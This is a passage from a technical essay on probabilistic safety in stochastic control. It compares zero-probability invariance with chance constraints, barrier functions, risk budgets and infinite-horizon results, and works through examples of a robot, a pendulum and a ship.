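A closed allowed set is not quite enough over a whole run, because the controller must stay in the maximal safe set, which may not be closed. In a modified version of the example, every number between 0 and 1 is allowed, but the system jumps from exactly ½ to a separate crash state. The allowed set is now closed, and the probability of ever crashing is still zero from every allowed state except ½, but the worst-case analysis still fails. The transition rule changes abruptly at ½, and the maximal safe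 set excludes ½ and is not closed.

Oh and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the maximal safe set is closed. Bertsekas's compactness condition is one way to guarantee this, because it makes the set compact and therefore closed. In a random system the control law must also be measurable, because otherwise probabilities may be undefined. Bertsekas showed that, for compact sets and a disturbance added to a continuous f, if any control law keeps the system in the set, a measurable one does too.

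The translation lets an engineer describe uncertainty with both bounds and probabilities in one model. Many engineers design systems for disturbances that are unknown but bounded. Oh and colleagues use such bounds to decide which actions are safe, and probabilities to choose the action with the best expected reward.

### Viability with a confidence level

In *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, Doyen and De Lara (2010) relaxed the viability kernel to allow some probability of failure. Their stochastic viability kernel at confidence level β contains the starting states from which some policy satisfies all the constraints, from the first step to a final time T, with probability at least β. In chance-constraint notation, β is 1 − δ. They suggest levels such as 90 or 99 per cent for cases where extreme events would make a worst-case requirement pointless.

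To find the kernel they compute V(t, x), the highest probability of respecting the constraints from time t onwards when the state is x. With a fixed allowed set, the calculation starts at the final time with V(T, x) = 1 if x is allowed and 0 if it is not. For earlier times,

V(t, x) = maxᵤ E[V(t + 1, f(t, x, u, w))] if x is allowed, and V(t, x) = 0 otherwise,

where the average is over the disturbance w. Disturbances at different times are independent and have the same distribution. A starting state belongs to the kernel at level β exactly when its value is at least β. One calculation therefore gives the kernels for all confidence levels.

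In their example the next state is x + u + w, where x is the current state, u is the control and w is the disturbance. The allowed states are −1, 0 and 1. The control must be −1 or 1, and the disturbance is −1 or 1 with probability p each, and otherwise 0. At −1 or 1 the controller can steer towards 0, which keeps the next state in the allowed set whatever the disturbance. At 0, whichever control it chooses, the disturbance equals the control with probability p, and the state then leaves the allowed set.

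Doyen and De Lara give a best survival probability of about 67 per cent for p = 0.01 and 40 steps starting from 0. This appears too low. It equals 0.99⁴⁰, which would be right if the state were at 0 before every step. But the control always moves the state, so without disturbances the system alternates between 0 and an edge and is at risk only every other step. Applying their recursion to the rules of the example gives about 82 per cent from any of the three states.

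At β = 0.8, all three states are therefore in the kernel. At β = 1, the kernel is empty for every positive p and any horizon of at least two steps, because the system can violate the constraint in one step from 0 and can move to 0 from either edge.

Doyen and De Lara describe the case β = 1 as very close to robust viability. They state that the two kernels coincide when there are countably many scenarios (sequences of disturbances up to time T) and each has positive probability. Uniform noise violates this condition because every individual scenario has probability zero. The kernels can then differ, as the example with one forbidden point shows.

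### Diffusions

Many models in physics and finance use continuous time and continuous noise. A diffusion is a process X that satisfies

dX = b(X) dt + σ(X) dW,

where b is the drift, σ sets the strength and direction of the noise, and W is Brownian motion. Over a short time h, a Brownian motion changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation √h. The drift moves the state by about b × h and the noise by about σ × √h. For h = 0.0001, √h is a hundred times as large as h, and the ratio grows without limit as h shrinks. No finite drift can therefore hold the state inside a set if the noise pushes across the boundary.

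Aubin and Da Prato (1990), in *Stochastic viability and invariance*, extended Nagumo's theorem to stochastic differential equations. They replaced the contingent cone to a set K with a set of pairs of a drift and a noise coefficient. A pair qualifies if a short step with that drift and noise, after a correction that becomes negligible as the step shrinks, ends in K with probability one. They proved that a closed convex set K is viable exactly when the equation's drift and noise coefficient form such a pair at every random starting point in K.

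They also applied their result to linear systems that have to stay in a subspace, such as a plane through the origin. The controller can cancel a drift that points out of the subspace, but it cannot cancel the noise, because the next random movement is unpredictable. The noise itself must therefore stay within the subspace.

For a set with a smooth boundary, the condition has two parts. The noise must have no component across the boundary, so σ(x)ᵀn(x) = 0. The drift, after a correction, must not point outwards:

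n(x) · (b(x) − ½ Σⱼ Dσʲ(x) σʲ(x)) ≤ 0,

where σʲ is the jth column of σ and Dσʲ is its matrix of derivatives. Abi Jaber, Bouchard and Illand (2016), in *Stochastic invariance of closed sets with non-Lipschitz coefficients*, trace the first results on such sets to Stroock and Varadhan, Friedman, and Doss. They credit this form of the condition to Da Prato and Frankowska, in *Invariance of Stochastic Control Systems*. The corrected drift is called the Stratonovich drift.

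Motion on a disc shows why the correction is necessary. Suppose the noise at each point x acts at right angles to the line from the centre to x, with strength |x|. On the edge of a disc of radius 1, the noise then acts along the tangent. But a small step of length s along the tangent ends at distance √(1 + s²) from the centre, or about 1 + s²/2. Since s² averages h over a time h, the noise alone moves the state outwards at a rate of ½. To keep the state in the disc, the drift at the edge must have an inward component of at least ½, which is also the condition the formula gives.

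Geometric Brownian motion, a common model of share prices, satisfies both parts of the condition for the non-negative numbers. Its equation is

dX = μX dt + σX dW,

where μ and σ are now constants. At X = 0 both the noise and the corrected drift vanish, so the process cannot cross into the negative numbers. The explicit solution confirms this and shows that a process that starts above zero never even reaches zero:

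Xₜ = X₀ exp((μ − σ²/2)t + σWₜ).

The Brownian motion Wₜ can take any real value, but the exponential is always positive. A set can therefore be invariant under unbounded noise if the noise shrinks to zero at the set's boundary. Whether it does depends on the set. If values of 1 or less were forbidden and the process started at 2, the noise would still have strength σ at the boundary, and the process would have a positive probability of crossing it. Noise of constant strength does not shrink to zero at any boundary.

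The guarantee also depends on continuous time. A simulation in discrete steps can enter the forbidden set even when the process itself has zero probability of doing so. A common simulation method holds the drift and noise fixed during each time step. With μ = 0, σ = 0.5 and a step of one time unit, the next value is X(1 + 0.5Z), where Z is a standard normal variable. This value is negative whenever Z is below −2, which happens with probability 2.3 per cent. With steps of 0.01, the probability per step falls below 10⁻⁸⁸, but it is not zero.

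Abi Jaber and colleagues extended the condition to processes whose noise coefficient has no derivative at the boundary, such as the square-root process, dX = b(X) dt + η√X dW, where √X has infinite slope at zero. They show that the non-negative numbers are invariant for this process exactly when b(0) ≥ 0. If b is constant, however, the process avoids reaching zero only when b ≥ η²/2, which is a classical result. An engineer who counts reaching zero as a failure needs this stronger condition. *Stochastic invariance in infinite dimension beyond Lipschitz coefficients* (2026) studies invariance in infinite-dimensional spaces.

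Treating chance as an opponent has an exact counterpart in continuous time. Da Prato and Frankowska compared a diffusion with a deterministic system that has the Stratonovich drift and in which an opponent chooses an input v(t) to replace the Brownian noise. A closed set is invariant for one system exactly when it is invariant for the other. Buckdahn, Quincampoix and colleagues later gave a short proof in *Another proof for the equivalence between invariance of closed sets* (2007). For geometric Brownian motion, the deterministic system is x′ = (μ − σ²/2)x + σxv(t). The opponent's input is multiplied by x, so it can bring x close to zero but cannot make it reach zero in finite time.

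### A mistaken guarantee for barrier functions

Robotics engineers often enforce invariance with a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. In a system without randomness, the controller chooses its input so that h′ ≥ −h. Then h may fall, but no faster than h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which never reaches zero. The method is attractive because the controller only has to check one inequality at a time and never needs an unbounded input near the boundary.

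*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended the method to diffusions by replacing h′ with the expected rate of change of h, and stated a theorem that any controller satisfying the new inequality keeps the system safe forever with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem with a simple counterexample and listed five papers that had used the guarantee.

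Their example is uncontrolled Brownian motion, where the safe set is the non-negative numbers and h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is zero, and 0 ≥ −x for every positive x, so the inequality holds. But Brownian motion starting from 1 reaches zero within one time unit with probability 32 per cent, within a hundred with probability 92 per cent, and eventually with probability one. The inequality constrains only the average of h, which stays at 1 even though individual runs cross the boundary.

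The error in the proof is that the intervals it divides time into may not cover all of time. The proof splits a run at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, and shows by induction that the required bound holds on each interval between crossings. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often in any following interval, however short. In their example, So and colleagues show that all the proof's crossing times after the initial time coincide, so the induction never gets past that moment, even after infinitely many steps.

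They then derived a condition that does guarantee safety. Let m be the expected rate of change of h and s the strength of the noise in h. For a system that starts in the interior of the safe set, it is enough that the controller maintains

m − s²/h ≥ −h²α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Unless the noise fades at the boundary, the term s²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero, and so must the inward push. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise notes that the control inputs need to be unbounded at the boundary. No real motor can meet that requirement.

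Even an unbounded push can be too weak to keep the system away from the boundary. In an example from So and colleagues, the noise has constant strength and the push satisfies m/s² = γ/hᵖ. If p is below 1, the push becomes infinite at the boundary, but the system still has a positive probability of reaching it. If p = 1, γ ≥ ½ is enough to prevent this, and if p is above 1, any positive γ is enough. The repaired condition requires γ ≥ 1 when p = 1, so it excludes some safe controllers. It also excludes geometric Brownian motion with μ < σ², even though it never reaches zero.

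When actuators are limited and the noise does not fade, a designer can instead estimate how likely the system is to stay safe. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) gives sufficient conditions for safety with probability one, and also proposes a barrier function for evaluating the probability that a run stays in the safe set.

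## The case for a tolerated probability of failure

Engineers often accept a positive tolerance because they see no way to avoid one. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) studied robots that explore unknown ground and argued that requiring certainty is too restrictive in most environments, because some very unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break the system. If they are right, every useful controller has some probability of failure, and the engineer must still choose one. In *Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu borrow risk analysis's definition of risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. Weighing that risk against the price of a better barrier requires a number for the probability.

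### The greatest probability of staying allowed

Let A be the set of allowed states and N the number of steps. Schmid and Lygeros represent the safety of a run as a product with one factor for each of the states s₀ to s_N. A factor is 1 if the state is in A and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 if every state is in A and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that the run stays in A throughout.

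The recursion that Doyen and De Lara used for their viability kernels gives the greatest such probability in an MDP too. Let Vₙ(s) be its value in state s with n steps left, so that V₀(s) is 1 if s is allowed and 0 otherwise. After a move to s′ the best probability is Vₙ₋₁(s′), whatever happened before, so

Vₙ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₙ₋₁(s′) if s is allowed, and Vₙ(s) = 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over the next states s′. Schmid and Lygeros credit the recursion to Abate, Prandini, Lygeros and Sastry (2008). With continuous states the sum becomes an integral, and a best action may fail to exist. Schmid and Lygeros rule this out by assuming that, in each state, the actions that reach any given survival probability form a compact set.

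For the robot, the recursion settles after two rounds.

| Steps left | Dock | Corridor | Ledge | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.9 |

A fall from the ledge takes two steps, so the ledge looks perfectly safe when only one step is left. An engineer who chooses too short a horizon will miss such dangers.

The safe set for a tolerance δ contains the states with V_N(s) ≥ 1 − δ. For any horizon of at least two steps, it contains only the dock and the corridor when δ is below 0.02. It also includes the ledge once δ reaches 0.02, and the slope once δ reaches 0.1.

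Schmid and Lygeros also obtain the values from a linear program. It looks for the smallest numbers Vₙ(s) that satisfy

Vₙ(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₙ₋₁(s′)

for every allowed state and every action, with V₀ equal to 1 on A and every Vₙ equal to 0 outside it. They prove that numbers satisfying these inequalities can never lie below the true survival probabilities. This matters for large models, where engineers have to settle for approximate solutions. An approximate solution that satisfies the inequalities can only overstate the chance of survival, so the resulting safe set may include states that do not belong there. With continuous states, a controller that takes its actions from the inequalities that hold with equality may also do worse than the program's values suggest. The engineer should therefore estimate the finished controller's survival probability separately.

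### A one-step test for a positive tolerance

An engineer can establish zero-probability safety by checking single steps, which is one of its attractions. A positive tolerance has a similar test, although it needs more than a list of safe actions. Wisniewski and Bujorianu use a non-negative function h of the state whose expected value never rises as the process runs. If h is at most h₀ at the start and at least h₁ everywhere in the forbidden set, the probability of entering that set is at most h₀/h₁. If the probability were higher, the runs that fail would be enough to raise the average of h above its starting value.

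Suppose the robot always returns to the dock when it can. Let h be 0 at the dock and in the corridor, 0.02 on the ledge, 0.1 on the slope and 1 after a fall. From the ledge, the average of h at the next step is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and from the slope it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Since h never rises on average, the probability of ever falling is at most 2 per cent from the ledge and 10 per cent from the slope, and in this example both bounds are exact.

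The same argument supports a weaker version of the refuted theorem about barrier functions, one that bounds the probability of entering the forbidden set. For Brownian motion that starts at 1 and stops on reaching 0 or 20, the average of h(x) = x stays at 1. This does not rule out reaching 20, but it implies that the process reaches 20 before 0 with probability at most 1/20, which is again the exact value.

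Finding a suitable h can be difficult. The best choice is the failure probability itself, which the engineer is trying to calculate. Wisniewski and Bujorianu therefore use convex optimisation to search for polynomials that satisfy the condition.

### The stronger guarantee and the finer description

A policy with zero probability of ever entering the forbidden set F satisfies every chance constraint on entering F, whatever the tolerance δ or the horizon. Satisfying a chance constraint for a single δ above zero does not guarantee zero probability, so zero-probability safety is the stronger guarantee. This comparison holds only if both requirements concern the same event. For example, a robot that never touches a wall may spend half its time within a metre of it, and so violate a 5 per cent limit on coming that close.

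Zero-probability safety gives a weaker description because it does not rank the states or policies it rejects. The ledge and the slope are examples of such states. For policies, suppose an engineer finds the robot on the ledge. A controller that heads for the dock will lose the robot with probability 2 per cent, and one that crosses repeatedly will lose it with certainty. Both fail the zero-probability test, so the test gives the engineer no reason to prefer the first.

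The rejected states can cover much of the range in which a machine operates. Omidi, Begum and colleagues computed survival probabilities for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright, under a bounded random disturbance. The allowed states had an angle of at most 0.3 radians and an angular velocity of at most 0.6 radians per second. The controller can keep the pendulum within these limits forever with probability one from a central region of states, has no chance of doing so from an outer region, and has an intermediate probability of success from the band between them. The elimination algorithm would reject this band along with the outer region.

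An engineer who cares only about avoiding F can have both the guarantee and the ranking. Omidi, Begum and colleagues show that, in a finite MDP, a single stationary policy maximises the probability of avoiding F forever from every starting state. That policy has zero risk wherever zero is attainable and the least possible risk everywhere else. The choice of definition therefore affects the controller only when taking a risk would bring some other benefit.

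Wisniewski and Bujorianu apply the tolerance to states, sets and starting distributions. They call a state p-safe if a process starting there has probability at most p of reaching the forbidden set before leaving its working region. A set is p-safe if all its states are. If the starting state is random, weak p-safety requires the average failure probability over starting states to be at most p. Suppose the robot starts at the dock with probability 0.6 and on the slope with probability 0.4, and always heads for the dock. Its average risk is 4 per cent, so it satisfies weak p-safety for p = 0.05, even though its risk from the slope is 10 per cent. When p is zero, weak p-safety requires every possible starting state to have zero risk, because an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero.

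### How to spend a tolerance

Suppose the robot starts at the dock, earns a reward for every crossing it begins, and may fall with probability at most 5 per cent over its whole life. A plan with a fixed number of crossings can then include at most two, which carry a total risk of 3.96 per cent.

That plan leaves about 1 per cent of the tolerance unused. The controller can use it by attempting a third crossing with probability q, where

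0.0396 + 0.9604 × 0.02 × q = 0.05,

so q is about 0.54. To follow this plan, the controller has to count its crossings and then randomise.

Starting from the dock, a controller without memory has a risk of either zero or one, so it cannot use a tolerance between the two. If it gives the robot a positive probability of leaving the dock and a positive probability of crossing, the robot will do both repeatedly until it falls.

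Moldovan and Abbeel similarly argue that engineers should judge whole policies and not label individual states or actions as safe, because safety depends on how often the system visits a state. In their example, two policies take the same action in the starting state, but one meets a required safety level of 0.8 and the other is certain to end in a trap.

The tolerated probability of falling limits what the robot can gain. The robot can fall only once, and each crossing has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a fall, so the probability of ever falling is 0.02 times the expected number of crossings. A 5 per cent tolerance therefore permits at most 2.5 crossings on average, whatever the plan.

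The plans can still behave very differently from one run to the next. The controller could choose at random at the start, with probability 0.05 of crossing until the robot falls and probability 0.95 of never leaving the dock. Crossing until the robot falls takes fifty crossings on average, so this plan also averages 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 crossings and has a 5 per cent risk. The chance constraint and the average reward therefore give no reason to prefer the counting plan. Many engineers would still refuse to run a controller that sometimes sets out to cross until it destroys the robot. To exclude it, they need a further constraint, such as a limit on the risk after each possible history.

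### Optimal policies with one random switch

Such lotteries also arise in reach–avoid problems, where the controller has to reach a goal while keeping the probability of entering F within a tolerance. In the example from Omidi, Begum and colleagues with a start, a goal and a state to avoid, a lottery reached the goal with probability 0.81, while the only permitted stationary policy never reached it. They also prove that some lottery is optimal in any finite reach–avoid problem that some policy can solve within the tolerance. The controller follows one stationary policy, switches once at random, and then follows another for ever. It needs only one bit of memory, to record whether it has switched.

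They compute the two policies from one linear program. For each state s and action a, the program finds a long-run frequency z(s, a) and a flow y(s, a), which describes how the system gets from its starting state to its long-run behaviour. Let z(s) and y(s) be the totals over all actions in s. Before switching, the controller chooses actions in proportion to y. In each state s that has a positive long-run frequency, it switches with probability

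z(s) / (z(s) + y(s)),

and from then on chooses actions in proportion to z. In states where the relevant total is zero, the construction uses the other set of numbers.

In the three-state example, each attempt ends the run with probability 0.1, and a run that ends is in the forbidden state with probability 0.1. If the tolerated risk is 0.09, the controller must eventually wait for ever in one run out of ten, so z is 0.1 at the start state. The other nine runs in ten need ten attempts each on average, so y is 9. The controller therefore switches to waiting with probability 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1 per cent, before each attempt. Over the whole run it switches with probability 0.1, which gives the same result as deciding by a single random draw at the start.

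The controller can use a clock instead of the extra bit. Omidi, Begum and colleagues cite a classical result that some policy depending only on the current state and the time matches the lottery's probability for each pair of state and action at every step.

The method was tested on a simulated ship steering for a port through random wind while avoiding an island and the river banks. The ship can also anchor permanently in a patch of shallow water.

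| Tolerated probability of a collision | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.15 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.35 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

Raising the tolerated probability of collision from 5 to 15 per cent makes the ship almost five times as likely to arrive. Whether that is worth three times as many collisions depends on the cargo and the crew, but the shipowner can at least see the choice. At a tolerance of 35 per cent the constraint has no effect, because the policy most likely to reach the port collides slightly less often than that.

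Memory mattered less for the ship than the three-state example might suggest. Omidi, Begum and colleagues compared the lottery with a stationary policy they built from the same linear program. At several tolerances, the ship was equally likely to reach the port under both. At the others, the lottery raised that probability by between 0.3 and 16 per cent, with the largest increase from 0.138 to 0.160. A better stationary policy may exist, so these figures do not measure the benefit of memory in general.

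Randomisation can also be a nuisance in practice. Moldovan and Abbeel found that their constrained optimisation usually produced random policies, which sometimes made the robot wander without exploring much. They replaced each random choice with the safest action the policy might have taken.

### When the odds change during a run

When the robot moves from the ledge to the slope, it leaves the 95 per cent safe set. The lottery at the dock is more extreme, because the risk rises from 5 per cent to certainty as soon as the controller draws the losing lot. Someone who relied on the 95 per cent figure might think the guarantee had failed.

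The original figure already includes these runs. Let M be the probability of eventual failure given the run so far. If the controller keeps to its policy, the average of M over all runs stays at its starting value. Wisniewski and Bujorianu's inequality applies with M in place of h, so the probability that M ever reaches a level q is at most the starting risk divided by q. A run with a starting risk of 5 per cent has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching a 50 per cent risk. For the robot on the ledge, the chance of ever reaching a 10 per cent risk is at most 0.02/0.1, or one in five, which is exactly the probability of moving to the slope.

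The guarantee fails if the controller applies the full 5 per cent tolerance afresh at every decision. If each crossing carries a 2 per cent risk, every crossing is within the tolerance, so the controller would keep crossing indefinitely and the robot would eventually fall with probability 1. To preserve the guarantee, the controller must subtract the risks it has already taken from the 5 per cent.

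Huh and Yang spread the unused tolerance over the expected length of the run. If the current policy has a 1 per cent probability of failure, the tolerance is 5 per cent, and the run is expected to last 200 steps, the spare 4 per cent allows an extra 0.02 per cent of risk per step. With several starting states, they use the smallest allowance, and a revised policy that stays within it still satisfies the tolerance from each of those states. The method requires every run to end, because the allowance per step would shrink to zero over an endless run.

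In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) object to methods that limit risk only over the next short interval, because the small risks accumulate. They work with diffusions, where noise often makes it impossible to guarantee safety, and control the long-run probability of staying safe directly. Let Q(x) be the probability of staying in the safe set for a chosen period ahead, starting from state x. They calculate Q for either the controller already in use or the best available one, depending on the design. They then require the average of Q over all runs to stay at or above 1 − ε at every time, where ε is the tolerated risk.

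To achieve this, the controller chooses inputs that keep the expected rate of change of Q at or above

−k(Q − (1 − ε)),

where k is a positive constant. Q may therefore fall while it is above the threshold, but more slowly as it gets closer, and below the threshold it must rise on average. Taking the average over all runs gives the same inequality for the average of Q, which therefore cannot cross the threshold from above. Wang and colleagues prove this for a wider class of functions on the right-hand side, assuming that the controller can always find an input that satisfies the inequality.

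Once Q is known, the controller only has to account for the immediate future. The inequality is linear in the control input, so a standard optimiser can enforce it quickly. The difficult part is calculating Q in advance, by simulation or by a version of the recursion.

The theorem bounds an average over runs, so with ε = 0.05 it allows 95 runs in a hundred to be safe while the other five are certain to fail. If failures are permanent, the probability of ever failing is still at most ε. A failed run has Q = 0 and any other run has Q at most 1, so the share of runs that have not failed is at least the average of Q, which is at least 1 − ε. If the system can leave the safe set and return, the theorem gives no such limit, because different runs may fail in different periods.

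### Limits at each time

Arapostathis and colleagues bound the distribution of the state at each time without accounting for earlier failures. This matters a great deal if a robot can get up after a fall, but makes no difference if it never does.

Suppose a repair crew puts a fallen robot back on the dock one step later, and the robot always leaves the dock and always crosses. The probability that it is in the fallen state at any given step never exceeds 2 per cent and settles at about 0.9 per cent. The robot therefore meets the 5 per cent limit at every step, but with probability one it will fall infinitely often, about once every 112 steps on average.

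The limit at each time suits the manager of a thousand such robots, who can expect about nine to be out of action at any moment and hire repair crews accordingly. It would be the wrong limit if people were riding on the robots.

### Budgets for expected violations

The repair crew's workload depends on the number of falls, which a budget on expected cost limits directly. By Markov's inequality, a budget of d on the expected number of violations also keeps the probability of any violation to at most d. A budget of one or more doesn't usefully limit the probability, but it can still be a good way to control costs. With a budget of one fall, the robot with a repair crew can make fifty crossings on average.

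Many algorithms for constrained MDPs discount later costs, which weakens the link between the budget and the probability. If a violation at step t costs γᵗ, a run that enters F by step N costs at least γᴺ, so

Pr(entering F by step N) ≤ d/γᴺ.

For a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a budget of 0.01, the bound on the probability of violation is 1 per cent at the start, 2.7 per cent after a hundred steps, and more than 100 per cent after about 460 steps. An engineer who reads the budget as a 1 per cent lifetime risk could be badly mistaken. A budget of zero avoids this problem, because every violation, however late, adds a positive amount to the discounted total.

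### A hardness result and its scope

In a known finite MDP, a computer can find the greatest probability of avoiding F for N steps by going through the model N times. Moldovan and Abbeel proved that a related problem, in which a robot does not know which MDP it is in, is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one.

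Moldovan and Abbeel consider a robot with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible MDPs. The robot leaves home under one policy and is recalled at a random time. They call the outward policy δ-safe if some return policy then brings the robot home with probability at least δ, averaged over the belief. Since δ is the required probability of success, the tolerated probability of failure is 1 − δ.

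The same return policy has to work for all the possible MDPs. In one example, the way home goes through one place in half of the possible MDPs and through another place in the other half. The robot knows that a way home exists, but setting out would be unsafe because it would not know which way to go back.

The proof uses 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three alternatives to hold. Moldovan and Abbeel construct a map where the way home has one stage per condition, and each stage has three possible states, one per alternative. The robot can move on from a state only if the corresponding alternative is true, and all assignments are equally likely under its belief. It has a positive probability of getting home exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition.

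The theorem is about deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists, but the proof tests one particular outward policy. In the proof's construction, the robot can also stay at home, which is always safe, so the difficulty is in checking policies that leave home.

The problem is hard because one unknown variable can control several transitions in different parts of the map. This does not happen in a known MDP, so the theorem does not count against ordinary chance constraints, but it does matter when a tolerance is combined with correlated uncertainty about the model. Moldovan and Abbeel instead impose a stricter condition that a computer can check. They replace the belief with a single average MDP and subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition. On a grid of 50 by 100 squares, with a required probability of 0.98, planning took about six seconds per step. The penalty makes the method cautious,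 and in one of their small examples it overestimated the probability of failure by a factor of two.

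## Whether zero can be attained under unbounded noise and over an infinite horizon

Moldovan and Abbeel's remark that some unlucky sequence of events can nearly always break a system is true in many standard models. Engineers often describe disturbances with the Gaussian distribution, under which a disturbance has a positive probability of exceeding any given limit. If one large disturbance can push the system out of its allowed states, no controller can reduce the probability of failure to zero. But if the system has to run forever, the same disturbances also make most positive tolerances impossible to meet.

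### Gaussian noise on a bounded interval

Suppose a controller has to keep a scalar state x between −1 and 1. The next state is x + u + w, where u is a control between −1 and 1, and w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.25, independent from step to step.

The best controller sets u = −x at every step, so the next state is w. No other choice gives a higher probability of landing in the allowed interval, because the bell curve is symmetric and highest in the middle. All allowed states are equally good, since the controller can cancel x from any of them. It fails only when the noise exceeds four standard deviations in either direction, which has probability 0.0000633 at each step, or about one in 15,800.

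| Steps | Probability of failure by then |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 46.9% |
| 100,000 | 99.8% |

At one step per second, the average time to the first failure is a little under four and a half hours.

The maximal safe set is empty because, for every state and control, the next state has a positive probability of lying outside the interval. Bertsekas's recursion, with the whole real line as the set of possible disturbances, therefore deletes every allowed state in its first round, however small or large that probability is.

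### Cutting off the tail

Now suppose the noise follows the same bell curve but never exceeds 1 in size. The recentred state always lands in the allowed interval, so the whole interval is controlled invariant and every allowed state is safe with probability one. The two noise models differ only in the 0.006 per cent of cases beyond the cut-off. An engineer who recorded a thousand disturbances from the Gaussian model would have a 94 per cent chance of seeing none larger than 1.

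A cut-off at 1.01 makes the maximal safe set empty again, because the possible next states cover a length of 2.02 and the allowed interval has length 2. The recentring controller would fail about once in 100,000 steps. The maximal safe set goes from the whole interval to empty as soon as the cut-off rises above 1, although the failure probability per step rises smoothly from zero.

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, show that in any model where the system can stay safe for ever, a tiny change can reduce the probability of doing so to zero from every state. At each step, with a small probability ε, they replace the normal transition with a random jump that may land outside the allowed set. The result holds for any positive ε, however small. For the robot, a one-in-a-million chance per step of an earthquake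 that knocks it over would make even the dock unsafe.

Over N steps, the same change lowers the probability of staying safe by at most Nε. An error in the model therefore shifts the probability in a finite-horizon chance constraint roughly in proportion to the error's size, whereas it can reverse the result of the zero-probability test. This is a weakness of the zero-probability definition, because nobody knows a machine's transition probabilities to within one in a million.

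A supporter of the definition can reply that real disturbances have limits, although an engineer may not know what they are. A motor has a maximum torque, for example, and the Gaussian model gives a positive probability to physically impossible gusts. Many engineers assume a limit of three standard deviations, which is 0.75 in this example. If the noise never exceeded 0.75 in magnitude, a controller could aim for any point between −0.25 and 0.25 and be perfectly safe. If the noise is really Gaussian, a controller that always aims for 0.25 fails with probability 0.135 per cent per step, 21 times as often as one that aims for zero. Within 1,000 steps, it fails with probability 74 per cent instead of 6. An engineer who assumed the limit would wrongly consider both controllers perfectly safe and see no difference between them.

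Chance constraints also depend on assumptions about rare disturbances. The figure of 0.0000633 assumes that the disturbance still follows a Gaussian distribution at four standard deviations, where engineers seldom have much data. Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom has heavier tails. Scaled to the same standard deviation, it exceeds ±1 on 0.36 per cent of steps, 56 times as often as the Gaussian. An engineer who misjudges how heavy the tail is will get the failure probability wrong by some factor, perhaps a large one, but one who misjudges the largest possible disturbance may call the whole interval safe when none of it is.

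### A chance of lasting safety implies a safe set

With Gaussian noise, every controller, including the recentring one, eventually fails with probability one. Over an infinite horizon, no controller can therefore keep the probability of failure below 100 per cent, so allowing a small risk instead of requiring zero does not help.

The same thing happens in a wide class of systems. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study a system with a fixed controller, where the next state is f(x, d) for the current state x and a disturbance d. They assume that f is continuous, that the allowed set is compact, and that the disturbances are independent with the same distribution, whose support is a compact set D. They then prove that two statements are equivalent:

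- From some allowed state, the system has a positive probability of staying in the allowed set for ever.
- The allowed set contains a non-empty compact set that no disturbance in D can push the system out of.

The second statement clearly implies the first. To prove the converse, let V(x) be the probability of staying allowed for ever from x, with V equal to zero outside the allowed set. For every allowed x,

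V(x) = E[V(f(x, d))].

Suppose V is positive somewhere, and let m be its largest value. At a state where V equals m, the average of V over the possible next states is also m. Since V never exceeds m, it must equal m at the next state with probability one. The same holds at every later step, so with probability one the system stays forever in the set of states where V equals m. These states are all allowed, so the probability of staying allowed from any of them is one, and m must be 1.

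The proof uses compactness and continuity to show that V has a largest value. Wu and colleagues show that V is upper semicontinuous, meaning that if a sequence of states approaches a limit, V at the limit is at least as large as any value that V approaches along the sequence. Such a function attains its maximum on a compact set. The states where V is largest form a closed set, so by the earlier argument about supports and closed sets, staying in that set with probability one is the same as staying in it under every disturbance in D.

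For a system of this kind, the highest probability of staying safe forever, taken over all allowed starting states, is therefore either zero or one.

Wu and colleagues use the theorem to certify systems from samples of the disturbance, and they trace the link between lasting safety and invariance to Tkachev and Abate. Their earlier theorem does not need bounded noise, so it covers the Gaussian example. It assumes a compact allowed set and a weakly continuous transition rule, which roughly means that a small change in the current state causes only a small change in the distribution of the next state. Tkachev and Abate call a set absorbing if, from each of its states, the next state is in the set with probability one.

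Their proof also shows how fast the probability of survival shrinks. Let Aₙ be the set of states from which the system stays allowed for n steps with probability one. These sets are compact and each contains the next, so if none is empty, their intersection is a nonempty absorbing set. If there is no absorbing set, some Aₘ must be empty. The greatest probability of surviving m steps, ρ, is then below one, and the probability of surviving km steps is at most ρᵏ. In the Gaussian example with the recentring controller, m is 1 and ρ is 0.9999367.

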